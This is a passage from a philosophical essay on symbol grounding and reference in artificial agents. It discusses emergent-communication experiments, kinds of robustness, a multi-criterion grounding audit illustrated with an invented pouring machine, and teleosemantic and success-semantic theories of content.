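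*The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) describes a similar game about colours. Humanoid robots with cameras walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker chooses a sample, finds a colour category that separates it from the others, and says the word for that category. The hearer points to the sample it matches to the word, and the game succeeds if this is the speaker's sample. Again the robots start with no categories or words, and they adjust the scores of both after each game. A population of 20 agents came to share a vocabulary and reached what Steels calls "almost total success". Agents that sorted colours without talking about them also learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories varied much more from agent to agent.

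Steels concludes that the symbol grounding problem has been solved, and that the agents' rising success is the "objective test" of this. He argues that the agents would have succeeded only at chance level if they had not formed meanings and coordinated their categories and words. They did far better, so he infers that they must have done both.

But Steels doesn't treat success as enough in every case. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could carry out commands such as going to the next room and approaching a big pyramid. Steels says that its semantics nonetheless came from the programmers, who had worked out in advance how to connect "big" and "pyramid" with its sensors. He says much the same of systems that learn words from examples that people have chosen. So on his view, two systems could follow commands equally well although only one had grounded its own symbols, because they acquired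 those symbols differently. His test therefore works only if a further condition on how the system acquired its symbols is already met.

His argument also assumes that agents can beat chance only by coordinating meanings. He calls a symbol grounded if it has an effective method for deciding which objects it applies to, such as a classifier that runs on camera data. The colour agents have such methods, and their success is good evidence that the methods of different agents agree, but weaker evidence about what the methods detect. The score would have been the same if the agents had agreed on some other difference between the samples, although it is easy to assume that the words are about colour because people chose coloured samples.

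### Neural networks that name photographs

This possibility became important when researchers replaced the robots' hand-written procedures with neural networks. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained pairs of networks on a version of Lewis's game that uses photographs of 463 kinds of object, from cats to cars. In each game the sender and receiver saw the same two images, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver then chose an image. Both received a payoff of 1 if the receiver chose the target and 0 otherwise. The networks learned only from this payoff.

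After 50,000 training games, all eight versions of the system succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games, but four of them used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object. To see whether the symbols matched human concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol that the sender most often used for them. They measured the share of objects in each group that belonged to its most common category, such as mammals or weapons. These shares ranged from 19% to 46% across the eight versions, well above what random assignment would give but far from a full match with the human categories.

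To discourage the networks from relying on details of particular images, Lazaridou and colleagues also showed the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua for one and a Boston terrier for the other. Success rates were between 92% and 100%, and the symbols matched the categories slightly better than before. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that the symbols stood for general properties of objects.

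Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games and found otherwise. They tested trained agents on pairs of "images" made of random noise, which show no objects. Agents trained on identical photographs succeeded in 95% of these games and agents trained on different photographs in 87%, where chance is 50%. The agents trained on identical photographs did worse, succeeding in only 72% of games, when the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object.

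Bouchacourt and Baroni also examined the internal vector into which each agent converts an image. To measure whether two systems agree on which images are similar, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in each system and then correlated the two lists. In successful runs of the game with identical photographs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but the correlation of each with the original image vectors was only 0.33. The agents' vectors had become aligned with each other but had stopped reflecting what people would say the pictures show. For example, the similarity of two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original vectors to −0.27 in the sender's, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

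Two symbols can be enough for 463 kinds of object because, in a game with two images, the agents need only agree on some way of ranking them. One symbol can then mean that the target ranks higher, and the other that it ranks lower. This can work even for images of noise, since they can be ranked too. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which image was the target in pairs of noise images, the sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs, which suggests that the sender was comparing the images rather than naming what was in either of them.

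These results are strong evidence that the symbols didn't refer to dogs or bayonets, but the symbols may still have referred to something. A symbol that means "the target is the one with more of this property" would have content, and that content could be true of noise as well as of photographs.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found that the problem persisted with better vision systems. After learning to tell photographs apart, their agents could communicate about noise roughly as well as they could about pairs of photographs that differ in who did what, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. As before, the agents' representations came to resemble each other and matched the images less closely.

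Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a training penalty that grew whenever the two agents' similarity patterns diverged from each other or from those of the original images. This stopped the drift, but success on photographs did not improve, and the agents still beat chance on noise. So agents with quite different internal representations had about the same success rate, and one could not detect the difference from the rate alone. Stopping the drift doesn't establish what the symbols refer to either, because an agent whose representations stay close to the image vectors may still use symbols for something that people would not notice.

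### Colour or brightness

Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention pixel intensity as the sort of cue such agents might use. An invented example shows why a success rate can't rule this out. A sender sees one tile at a time, and a receiver who can't see the tile puts it in the left or right bin. Half the tiles are red and belong on the left, and half are blue and belong on the right. The pair succeeds when the receiver puts the tile in the correct bin.

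In the first batch of 100 tiles, every red tile is bright and every blue tile is dark. One sender detects colour and sends A for red and B for blue. Another detects only brightness and sends A for bright and B for dark. Both senders and their receivers score 100%, and both senders' signals carry 1 bit of information about colour and 1 bit about brightness. Playing more games with such tiles would never distinguish the two senders.

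In a second batch, five red tiles are dark and five blue tiles are bright, so colour and brightness match on 90 tiles out of 100. In a third batch, they match on only 50.

| Tiles on which colour and brightness match | Success, colour sender | Success, brightness sender | Information about colour, brightness sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 90 of 100 | 100% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
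| 50 of 100 | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |

The figure of 0.53 comes from the same formula as before. When the brightness sender sends A, the tile is red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A sender that detects colour but sends the wrong signal for 10 tiles out of 100, spread equally over the two colours, would also score 90% and convey 0.53 bits about colour. The brightness sender's errors would all fall on the ten mismatched tiles, so distinguishing the two senders requires looking at which games they lose as well as how many.

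The game with photographs is even harder to interpret, because the correct answer is whichever image the sender had as its target. Suppose the receiver has to pick the target from a red tile and a blue tile, one of them brighter. If both agents go by brightness, they will score 100% even when colour and brightness are unrelated. Making the two properties vary independently lowers the score only if success depends on one of them in particular.

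Dessí and colleagues found something like this in actual networks. Their objects had five features, each with four equally likely values, and the receiver had to tell a target from one other object. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the agents succeeded in 98.6% of games. But in each run the messages carried much more information about three of the features than about the other two, and those three features differed from run to run. Two random objects have a 1 in 64 chance of sharing the values of three given features, so a code that ignored the other two could succeed about 99% of the time. A population that talked about colour, shape and size would get practically the same score as one that talked about size, texture and position.

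Researchers can make the game harder by giving the receiver more images to choose from, which rules out more shortcuts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) considers a game in which the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, and examines what would make the messages convey what the images show rather than act as arbitrary codes computed from them. Even with 128 images, a long enough arbitrary code could identify the target.

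### Results from 2025 and 2026

The agents in the examples so far at least agreed with each other. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found that perfect success doesn't guarantee even this agreement. The researchers used Lewis's game with two states and two acts, and let each agent play both roles. The sender never saw what the receiver did, and the receiver never saw the state. Neither knew in advance which act suited which state, and after each game they learned only their reward.

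Suppose again that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent 1 sends A for red, and Agent 2 opens the switch on A. When they change roles, Agent 2 sends A for green, and Agent 1 closes the switch on A. Each agent sends B for the other colour, and they never fail. But if Agent 1 received the A it sends for red, it would close the switch instead of opening it. Kondylidis and colleagues measured how often the sender, given its own signal, would have acted as the receiver did. Over 1,000 repetitions, pairs of agents ended training with the maximum reward, but by this measure they agreed in only 49% of games. They always agreed in about 40% of the repetitions and never agreed in another 40%.

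A third agent exposes the disagreement because it would have to open the switch when one partner sends A and close it when the other does, and these agents do not keep a separate code for each partner. When a third agent joined a trained pair, the average reward had recovered to only 80% of the maximum after another 10,000 games. When three agents all talked to one another from the start, they agreed in 98% of games, and a fourth could join them without lasting trouble. Having three agents was not enough if two of them never talked to each other during training, because those two could then both use one code for sending and the opposite code for receiving.

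Kondylidis and colleagues call these cases successful misunderstandings, which assumes that a signal should mean the same thing in both directions. But each direction is a perfect code on its own. One could say that A means red when Agent 1 sends it and green when Agent 2 does, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Neither agent would then be wrong about anything. The experiment shows that success is a poor test of whether agents share a vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether their signals refer.

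Language models now play these games too. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model invent a code for eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each of 200 rounds, the sender saw four of the objects and sent a short string of letters, and the receiver guessed which of the four was the target. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from a record of recent rounds and, in some versions, from notes they kept. With 25 possible messages and a private notebook for each agent, the receiver chose correctly in an average of 87% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 25% by chance. The average is from three runs with one model, and Talebirad and colleagues describe their results as indicative rather than conclusive.

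The version without notebooks and with 27 possible messages is more informative about reference. The agents succeeded in 66% of the late rounds, although on average three quarters of the objects shared their most common message with at least one other object. The receiver used the context to make up for this. If a message could stand for a small red circle or a large blue square, and only one of them was among the four candidates, the receiver could easily pick the right one. The success rate therefore measured what the message and the situation conveyed together, and it overstated how precise the messages were.

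Some researchers now look for more than task success. The central question of *Lexical Consensus* (2026) is whether a new word becomes a stable mapping over perception that agents share and can use in both directions. But agents are still usually rewarded for correct guesses. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), for example, a speaker utters a word for an object in a scene, and the agents receive a reward when the listener picks out that object.

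### Does communication presuppose meaning?

One objection to all these experiments is that communication can spread or coordinate content but can't create it. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi raise a version of this objection against explaining meaning by Wittgenstein's language games. In Wittgenstein's example, a builder calls "slab" and a co-worker brings him one, and the word's meaning lies in its use between them. Taddeo and Floridi object that this presupposes speakers who already belong to a community and share means of communication.

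Taddeo and Floridi judge every proposed solution to the symbol grounding problem by the zero semantic commitment condition. Under this condition, the designer may not build meanings into the agent, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, provided these are not already semantic. Taddeo and Floridi report that eight earlier proposals, all based on sensing and acting, break the condition.

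The objection has less force against Vogt's robots than against Wittgenstein's builders. The first time the hearer receives "tyfo", it has not yet linked the word to any light, so the procedure picks one at random. With four lights in view, this link is right about a quarter of the time. When it leads to a success, the scores go up, and both robots are more likely to use the word in the same way again. We can describe this process without saying that "tyfo" means anything, so the experiment doesn't seem to depend on assuming that the words refer.

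Steels's agents could sort colour samples into categories without exchanging any words, and communication then made their categories more alike. If those categories have content, communication didn't supply all of it. The designers also gave the agents a script for taking turns, attending to the same samples and pointing. Pointing works only if both agents treat it as indicating a sample, and the designers built that in. Steels's experiments can show how a word comes to refer once agents can sort things and indicate them to each other, but they don't completely solve the grounding problem.

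Taddeo and Floridi propose to begin with the agent's own actions instead. Their imaginary robot enters a certain internal state whenever it turns left, and a second part of the robot links a symbol to that state, which serves as the symbol's first meaning. The robot's goals play no part, and nobody needs to judge whether it succeeded, so the proposal satisfies the condition. But even a mistaken left turn produces the state that gives the symbol its meaning, so the symbol cannot be false at this first stage. Its link to the action looks like the wet rock's link to the rain. Taddeo and Floridi add communication between agents only later, whereas the advantage of Lewis's game is that it distinguishes getting things right from getting them wrong from the start.

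### Does the scoring smuggle meaning in?

That difference comes from the score, and a critic can object that the score comes from people. In the photograph game, a program has a record of which image is the target and rewards the agents accordingly. The objection looks stronger in Vogt's case. The robots were supposed to find out for themselves whether they had picked the same light, but attempts to build such feedback physically had failed, so Vogt assumed that the robots had it. In the experiment, this feedback came from comparing the sensor data behind the two robots' choices. Neither robot could have done this alone, so they depended on something outside them to determine whether they had referred to the same thing.

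After each game, the robots found out only whether they had succeeded, not which word should go with which light. If every robot had swapped "tyfo" with the name of another light, the scores would have been the same, so the scoring didn't supply the vocabulary. It did determine that the game was about lights, because the robots succeeded by choosing the same light and not, for example, by facing the same way. The experimenter's scoring rule limits what signals can usefully be about, and the agents' learning determines which signal is about which of those things.

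Whether this breaks the condition depends on how strictly one reads it. The comparison of sensor data is mechanical and could occur without anyone understanding it. If each robot's battery charged only when both robots stood under the same lamp, because their combined weight closed a switch, the robots could follow the same learning rule without a judge, and their words would develop in the same way. It would be odd if "tyfo" referred to a lamp in this version but not in Vogt's merely because a person had set up the comparison in Vogt's. A scoring program can shape the robots' words without understanding them, just as leopards shaped monkeys' alarm calls without knowing what the calls meant.

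The objection is stronger when applied to the agents' inputs. Lazaridou and colleagues fed their agents vectors from a network that had already learned to sort photographs into human categories, so people had supplied some of the relevant distinctions in advance. The agents nonetheless drifted away from those distinctions when the reward didn't require them. Talebirad and colleagues gave their agents far more help, providing English descriptions such as "red" and "circle" and instructing them to use the same code for the same object. The researchers accept that the agents map arbitrary signals onto meanings that are already structured. If such a code refers to red circles, it may do so only because "red circle" already did, so its success can't show that reference arose within the game.

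### Success that shapes the signals

The experiments also suggest a stronger reply to both objections, which a teleosemanticist could give. In Vogt's and Steels's games, success determines which words survive, as well as showing how well they work. When a word leads to the right light, its score rises, so the robots use it more often and its score may rise again. After thousands of games, "tyfo" is still in use because it brought hearers to a particular light. This history of selection fits the schema of teleosemantics, with the speaker as producer, the hearer as consumer, and the presence of that light as the condition that explains their past successes.

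On this view, success during learning is part of what gives a signal its content, since without it the signal would have no function. Success in a test after learning has stopped comes too late to do this, and is at most evidence of how well the signal performs its function. Steels's rising curve covers the learning period, so it records part of the process that could make his agents' words refer. The 95% that Bouchacourt and Baroni measured on noise is a test result, so it gave the symbols no new content, but it helps show which properties of photographs the agents had been relying on.

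The reply also explains what the misleading cases have in common. If a signal's content is whatever condition explains its past success, a high score guarantees that some such condition existed, but not that it was the one the experimenter had in mind. Agents trained on photographs of dogs and bayonets only needed to agree on which of two images was the target, and a low-level difference between the images was enough for that. Selection may therefore have given their symbols content about that difference, or about the target, but it gave them none about dogs. For the tiles, where the bins depend on colour, Millikan's theory probably implies that the brightness sender's signal is about colour, and Neander's that its detector is about brightness. The two theories disagree in the same way over chargers and lamps.

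The reply has limits, because some things persist through training for reasons other than success. The penalty that Kouwenhoven and colleagues added pushed the agents' representations towards the original images whether or not the receiver guessed correctly. Any resemblance the penalty preserved therefore has a different history from the symbols, which training kept because of their effect on the receiver.

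Talebirad and colleagues' agents are a less clear case. Their parameters never changed, and the sender rewrote its notebook after every round. A code that was still in the notebook after 150 rounds may have stayed there because it had worked, which would be a kind of selection. But the model may also have kept it because it was instructed to reuse codes. Some senders also gave an established code to a different object, even though this made the receiver's experience useless. To find out which codes were kept because they had worked, one would have to change the outcomes of some rounds and see which entries disappeared.

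## Robustness, and audits that measure grounding on several scales

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents kept succeeding when random noise replaced the photographs, and this robustness counted against the idea that their symbols referred to dogs. Elsewhere, philosophers and engineers treat robustness as a sign that a state does refer. These conclusions differ partly because people use "robustness" to mean at least three different things.

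### Three kinds of robustness

A whole system has outcome robustness if it reaches the same result in varied conditions, like a driver who never runs out of petrol, whatever the weather and traffic. Link robustness is a property of the relation between a state and its referent. A fuel gauge has it if the needle keeps following the fuel level on hills, in frost and when the battery is weak. Stability of meaning is a property of an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each state. To measure it, someone disturbs a state by a stated amount and records how far the meaning moves. If a jolt shifts the needle by a millimetre and the reading by half a litre, the meaning is fairly stable under jolts of that size.

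A representation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A driver who fills the tank every Monday never runs out of petrol, even if the needle stuck years ago. Another driver has an excellent gauge but ignores it and keeps running out. The stuck needle's meaning is perfectly stable, because no jolt moves it, but its position has no link to the fuel level. A digital gauge can have an unstable meaning and still track the fuel. Suppose it stores 20 litres as the binary number 010100. Flipping the first digit turns this into 110100, or 52 litres, so the meaning is very unstable under such errors. But if digits never flip on the road, the stored number may still follow the fuel level perfectly.

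### Robust failure

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes outcome robustness part of an account of representation. On this account, a system's internal state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold together:

- R carries information about z, meaning that the mutual information between them is above zero.
- The system can use this information, so that its behaviour towards z can vary with R in a way that fits R's supposed content.
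- Using the information enables the system to behave robustly towards z.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman holds that these conditions are sufficient for representation and takes no position on whether they are necessary. They exclude many cases. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map concerns ink.

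Yetman calls behaviour robust if minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never happen, would not disrupt it. Yetman requires robustness because explaining such behaviour is what justifies positing representations in science. In an example Yetman borrows from Shea, a squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ each time, but a single explanation covers all the cases if the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it.

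Shea also ties representation to success, holding that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman thinks this is too strong. A traveller who lines up the map of Toronto with her compass will robustly reach her destination. If she lines it up the wrong way round, she will robustly fail, even though the map is the same and still accurate. A theory that required success would imply that she has a map only in the first case, which Yetman considers obviously false.

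The example works well as long as the traveller's failures depend on the map. Suppose she wants to go three blocks north and two blocks east. With the map reversed, she ends up three blocks south and two blocks west. If the printer had drawn the destination elsewhere, she would have ended up somewhere else. The map explains where she goes just as precisely as it would if she used it properly. Yetman also imagines a traveller who makes only half of the right turns that the map calls for. This case is less convincing, because she could end up almost anywhere, and someone without a map would fail to arrive just as robustly.

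A paper map is also a special case, since its content comes from mapmakers, and it would still be a map of Toronto if it lay in a drawer and enabled no behaviour. A delivery cart could form an internal map of a hospital without a mapmaker, by being rewarded for reaching the right rooms. If a technician then crossed two wires, so that the cart turned left whenever it would have turned right, it would reliably go to the wrong rooms, but it seems right to say that its map would still represent the hospital. Millikan can say this too, because on her theory past success fixed the map's content. The argument therefore defeats theories that require success now, but not those that require it at some time in the past.

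Suppose the cart's wires had been crossed from the start and it had never reached a right room. Yetman's conditions could still count its map as a representation of the hospital, provided the map guided the cart to the wrong rooms in a systematic way. But they would not determine what each part of the map represents, because mutual information stays the same if the labels are swapped. Similarly, if the sender in Lewis's game uses A for red and the receiver always does the wrong thing, one can say that A means red and the receiver misuses it, or that A means green and the sender is always wrong. Yetman sets out to show that language models represent something and deliberately leaves open what they represent. The argument makes it plausible that a state can be about a feature without ever leading to success. Robust failure doesn't settle the harder question of whether the state could also be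 right or wrong about that feature.

### What an auditor has to declare

Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose auditing how far a system is grounded, on several scales, instead of asking whether it is grounded. Stability of meaning is central to their proposal. They distrust accuracy as a single score because a system that labels a fixed set of test items correctly may fail when someone makes a typing error or rephrases the question.

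An auditor first declares four conditions: the context, such as a particular kitchen and speaker; the type of meaning, which may concern the world, inferences or social norms; the perturbations, which Quigley and Maynard call the threat model; and the reference distribution, which is the population of situations that the audit covers. The auditor also needs an intended meaning I(x) for each expression x, a measure d of the distance between two meanings, and tolerances that set how much distance is acceptable. Finally, the auditor needs a way to read off the meaning g(x) that the system gives to x. For a robot this may be where it goes, while for a language model it may require a probe, a small program trained to read information from internal states.

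In this invented example, a kitchen machine pours water on spoken command. "Cup" is supposed to mean 200 ml and "glass" 300 ml, and a user can put "half" or "double" before either word. During training, a scale weighed the water, and a learning rule strengthened whatever internal links had led to an amount within 10 ml of the intended one. The trainers never used "half cup" or "double glass". The auditor measures the distance between the poured and intended amounts in millilitres and allows up to 10 ml.

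| Command | Intended (ml) | Poured (ml) | Error (ml) | Half or double what the machine pours for the single word (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 200 | 204 | 4 | – |
| Glass | 300 | 296 | 4 | – |
| Half cup (new) | 100 | 103 | 3 | 102 |
| Double cup | 400 | 406 | 6 | 408 |
| Half glass | 150 | 149 | 1 | 148 |
| Double glass (new) | 600 | 560 | 40 | 592 |

### The criteria, applied to the machine

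Preservation requires single words to keep their intended meanings:

d(g(x), I(x)) ≤ ε, for every single word x

The largest error for a single word is 4 ml, so the machine passes. Correlational faithfulness applies the same formula, with its own tolerance, to whole expressions. The largest error for an expression is 40 ml, for "double glass". The machine gets three of the four combinations right, but it fails if the auditor requires every combination to be within 10 ml.

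Compositionality requires the meaning of a combination to follow from the meanings that the system itself gives to the parts:

d(g(f(x₁, …, xₙ)), F(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ))) ≤ δ

In this formula, f is a way of combining words and F is the matching operation on meanings. For the machine, F halves or doubles an amount. The machine pours 296 ml for "glass", so it should pour 592 ml for "double glass", but it is off by 32 ml. The other combinations are off by 1 or 2 ml. Quigley and Maynard add a second measure, β, which is the share of new combinations that come within tolerance of the intended meaning. The machine gets one of its two new combinations right, so β is ½.

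The two measures together help locate the fault. Since 592 ml would have been close enough to 600, the machine's meaning for "glass" was good enough, and the error arose in the doubling. A network in a later version of the paper has the same fault. Quigley and Maynard trained it to move to points on a plane in response to commands such as "red north", which means one unit north of a red landmark, and they counted an answer as correct if it fell within 0.5 units of the target. It got all six trained combinations and one of two new ones right. It missed the other, "red west", by 0.58 units, although the sum of its own meanings for "red" and "west" was only 0.115 units from the target. With a tolerance of 0.6, the network would have passed on every command.

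Etiological faithfulness concerns causes. The auditor picks out an internal mechanism M and compares how often the system succeeds with M switched on and off:

average causal effect = Pr(success with M on) − Pr(success with M off) ≥ η

The system must also have acquired M because M improved success on tasks of this kind. In the pouring machine, M is the part that responds to "half" and "double". Without it, the machine pours 204 ml for both combinations with "cup" and 296 ml for both with "glass", and all four are wrong. Removing M therefore lowers the success rate from 0.75 to 0, an effect of 0.75, well above a threshold of, say, 0.1. The machine also meets the historical condition if the learning rule kept M because M led to the right amounts. If an engineer had installed an identical part by hand, the effect would still be 0.75, but the machine would fail the historical condition.

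Authenticity in its weak form requires the mechanisms that give expressions their meanings to operate inside the system. The strong form also requires the system to have acquired those mechanisms through its own learning or evolution. The pouring machine meets the strong form, but a machine that sent each recording to a person who then set the valve would not meet even the weak form. The later version of the paper assigns credit to each component separately and counts anything the auditor supplies as part of the measuring instrument. For example, Quigley and Maynard tested some word vectors by pooling the vectors for an adjective and a noun to represent a phrase. This rule gives the vectors no credit for composing meanings, because the auditors did the composing.

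### How the choice of perturbations changes the result

Robustness, in the audit, is stability of meaning. For each internal state r, the auditor considers every declared perturbation u up to a certain size s and finds the largest change in meaning that any of them causes. This change must stay within a bound, ω(s), for a large enough share of states:

Pr[ largest d(A(r), A(u(r))), over all u of size at most s, ≤ ω(s) ] ≥ 1 − α

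A(r) is the meaning the auditor reads from r. The probability is taken over the reference distribution, and 1 − α is the share of cases the auditor requires.

Suppose the pouring machine turns each command into a voltage at its valve, and each volt releases 100 ml. Electrical noise of up to 0.05 volts then shifts the amount by at most 5 ml for any command. Now suppose a kitchen fan drowns out the word "half" but no other word. For "half cup", the machine pours 204 ml instead of 103, a shift of 101 ml, and for "half glass" it pours 296 ml instead of 149, a shift of 147 ml. The amounts for the other four commands don't change.

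| Perturbation | How often users say "half" | Share of cases demanded | Smallest bound that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise up to 0.05 volts | In 2 of 6 commands | 90% | 5 ml |
| Fan | In 2 of 6 commands | 90% | 147 ml |
| Fan | In 2 of 6 commands | 60% | 0 ml |
| Fan | In 5% of commands | 90% | 0 ml |

All four rows describe the same machine. Quigley and Maynard intend robustness to be relative in this way, and they ask auditors to report it separately for each kind of perturbation. But a reader told only that the machine is "robust" learns almost nothing, and an auditor who wants a flattering result can get one in several ways.

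An audit can also overstate robustness by using the average effect of a disturbance instead of the worst. Quigley and Maynard disturbed the internal state of their navigating network by a fixed amount, 0.5. Over 256 random directions, its output moved by an average of 0.095 units. In the worst direction it moved by 0.84, enough to carry a perfect answer outside the radius of 0.5 that counted as success. The formula requires the worst case, but most people would try random sampling first, and it would make the network look nearly undisturbed.

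Their test of word vectors shows how much an audit's result can depend on which cases it excludes. They introduced typing errors and measured how far a phrase's vector turned, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single error put 86.8% of the altered words outside the system's vocabulary, and they dropped those words. The median shift among the remaining phrases was 0.241, and it changed little with more errors. When they instead counted each excluded phrase as a maximal shift, the median at three errors rose to 1.

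A small shift can also be a bad result. Replacing a word with its opposite turned the vectors by a median of 0.252, slightly less than the 0.267 for replacing it with a synonym, although the change in meaning should have turned them further. As with the agents that communicated about noise, robustness is evidence of reference only when the perturbation leaves the supposed referent unchanged.

### The verdicts

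Quigley and Maynard apply their criteria to three larger cases: language models, human language, and model-theoretic semantics, in which logicians assign each word an item in a mathematical structure and calculate which sentences are true.

| Criterion | Model-theoretic semantics | Language models trained only on text | Human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Weak form only | Strong for linguistic tasks, weak for claims about the world | Strong |
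| Preservation | Exact, because the logician stipulates the meanings | Holds for many words, on average | Holds, given the context |
| Correlational faithfulness | Exact, for the same reason | Good on familiar kinds of text | Good |
| Etiological faithfulness | Fails | Plausible for linguistic tasks, not established for tasks in the world | Met through learning and social correction |
| Robustness | One typing error can change the meaning completely | Good for small changes, poor for adversarial prompts | Good for everyday disturbances |
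| Compositionality | Exact | Partial | High, apart from idioms |

Model-theoretic semantics scores perfectly on any criterion that measures only agreement with the intended meaning, because a logician stipulates which item "cat" stands for. Nothing in the calculation connects that item with cats. This result is the best argument for including criteria about causes and history. Without them, a list of stipulations would look better grounded than a child who is learning to speak.

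The other two columns are less secure, so the table compares arguments rather than scores. Quigley and Maynard did not measure human language, and they present their verdict on it as an expectation. For language models, they rely on other researchers' findings and on what the training rewards.

The contributions measured in the navigating network and the word vectors depend on which part the auditor disables and how. When the researchers restricted the network to the first word of each command, the seven commands that had succeeded all failed, an effect of 0.875. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, agreement with human judgements about which words are related fell from 0.787 to 0.495, close to chance. This effect of 0.292 is above the threshold of 0.1. Removing the ten strongest dimensions from the vectors lowered agreement only to 0.743, an effect of 0.044, which is below the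 threshold.

Both experiments show only what the mechanisms contribute now. Quigley and Maynard accept that they have not established, for either system, that training kept the mechanism because of the effect they measured. They suggest retraining the network with a reward that ignores directions, but have not done so. The gap is wider for the word vectors, because training rewarded predicting which words occur together, whereas the audit measured agreement with human ratings.

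### What the audit leaves to theories of meaning

Preservation, correlational faithfulness and β measure performance against the auditor's standard. Robustness and the deviation δ compare the system only with itself, so a system could score perfectly on both and still be wrong about everything. Etiological faithfulness depends on both present causes and history, and the strong form of authenticity also depends on history.

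Quigley and Maynard describe their criteria as diagnostic and stay neutral on whether meaning depends only on a system's internal states or also on the world around it. In the later version they leave the question of underived aboutness, and Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic commitment condition, to theories of content. But their definition of grounding requires that selection favoured the match between actual and intended meanings because that match causes success, which sounds like teleosemantics.

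The resemblance is partly misleading. On Millikan's theory, a state's history determines what the state is about. In the audit, the auditor first decides what an expression is supposed to mean, then uses history only to establish whether selection favoured a match with that meaning. If two auditors examined the docking robot's lamp state, one taking chargers as the intended meaning and the other lamps, they would record different errors, and the audit would give them no way to decide which standard was right. Quigley and Maynard call a system an "effortful failure" if training selected its mechanisms but they track the wrong targets. A teleosemanticist might reply that the system represents the targets training selected for, and that these are wrong only from the auditor's point of view.

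Audits need an intended meaning, which also limits what they can detect. Nobody intended "tyfo" to name a particular light before Vogt's robots began to use it that way. An auditor could adopt the robots' usage as the standard, but would first have to work out what the word referred to, which an audit can't determine.

### Near and distant meanings

Robustness does not determine reference, because a state can refer to something other than what it stays linked with across the widest range of conditions. In a fuel gauge, the needle moves with the current in a wire, the current varies with the height of a float, and the float rises and falls with the fuel. In normal conditions, the needle's position indicates all three. But its link with the current depends only on a working needle, while its link with the fuel also depends on sound wiring and a float that moves freely. The needle therefore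 stays linked with the current across a wider range of conditions, even though it refers to the fuel.

Suppose each of the three steps from fuel to needle works in 95% of conditions, and failures are independent. Then the needle's link with the current holds in 95% of conditions, its link with the float in about 90%, and its link with the fuel in about 86%. A rule that chose the most robust link would imply that the gauge is about the current. Information theory leads to the same result, because if the fuel affects the needle only through the float, the needle cannot carry more information about the fuel than about the float. By the same rule, a frog's visual state would be about its retina, and any robot's states would be about its sensors. Reference to these nearby causes would be the least prone to error but also the least useful, since a driver wants to know about the fuel and a frog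 needs to find flies.

Engineers and evolution can make distant links more robust by adding ways to compensate for failures. Suppose a car also has a meter that counts the litres burnt, and a computer that switches to the meter when the float sticks. If the float and meter each work in 90% of conditions and fail independently, and the computer always chooses one that works, the display follows the fuel in 99% of conditions but the float in only about 90%. The display's distant link to the fuel is now more robust than its link to either sensor. The perceptual constancies in Schulte's theory work in a similar way.

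This helps, but the difficulty remains, because the display follows the computer's estimate of the fuel even more reliably than it follows the fuel. The rule would now imply that the display is about the estimate. A better reply is that the arrangement makes sense only as a way to keep the display matched to the fuel, since nobody would install a second sensor and a switch to track the float. But this reply appeals to what the arrangement is for, and so to a designer's purpose or a history of selection. Link robustness is a good measure of how well the gauge tracks the fuel once a function has made the fuel the referent, but it doesn't determine the referent.

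The same pull affects audits, where the auditor has to choose the intended meaning. Suppose falling water pressure makes the pouring machine release 10% less water at the same voltage. An auditor who takes "cup" to mean an amount of water will find that its meaning has shifted by about 20 ml, from 204 ml to 184 ml. Another who takes it to mean a valve setting will find no shift, and can report a more robust machine even though the user still gets too little water.

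## Theories that make success part of what content is

Some philosophers hold that a state means what it does partly because of the successes it leads to. On this view, performance helps set the standard it is judged by, whereas an auditor of the pouring machine has to decide what "cup" means before measuring whether the machine gets it right. These philosophers disagree about which successes matter, and even about whether a success has to have happened.

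### Beliefs and the actions they guide

In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. He suggested that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous because its refusal is useful if, and only if, they really are poisonous. In the 1990s Jamie Whyte developed this remark into a theory called success semantics. Slightly tightened, it comes to this:

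A belief B has content p if and only if p is the least demanding condition under which, for every desire D, the action that B and D would together cause satisfies D.

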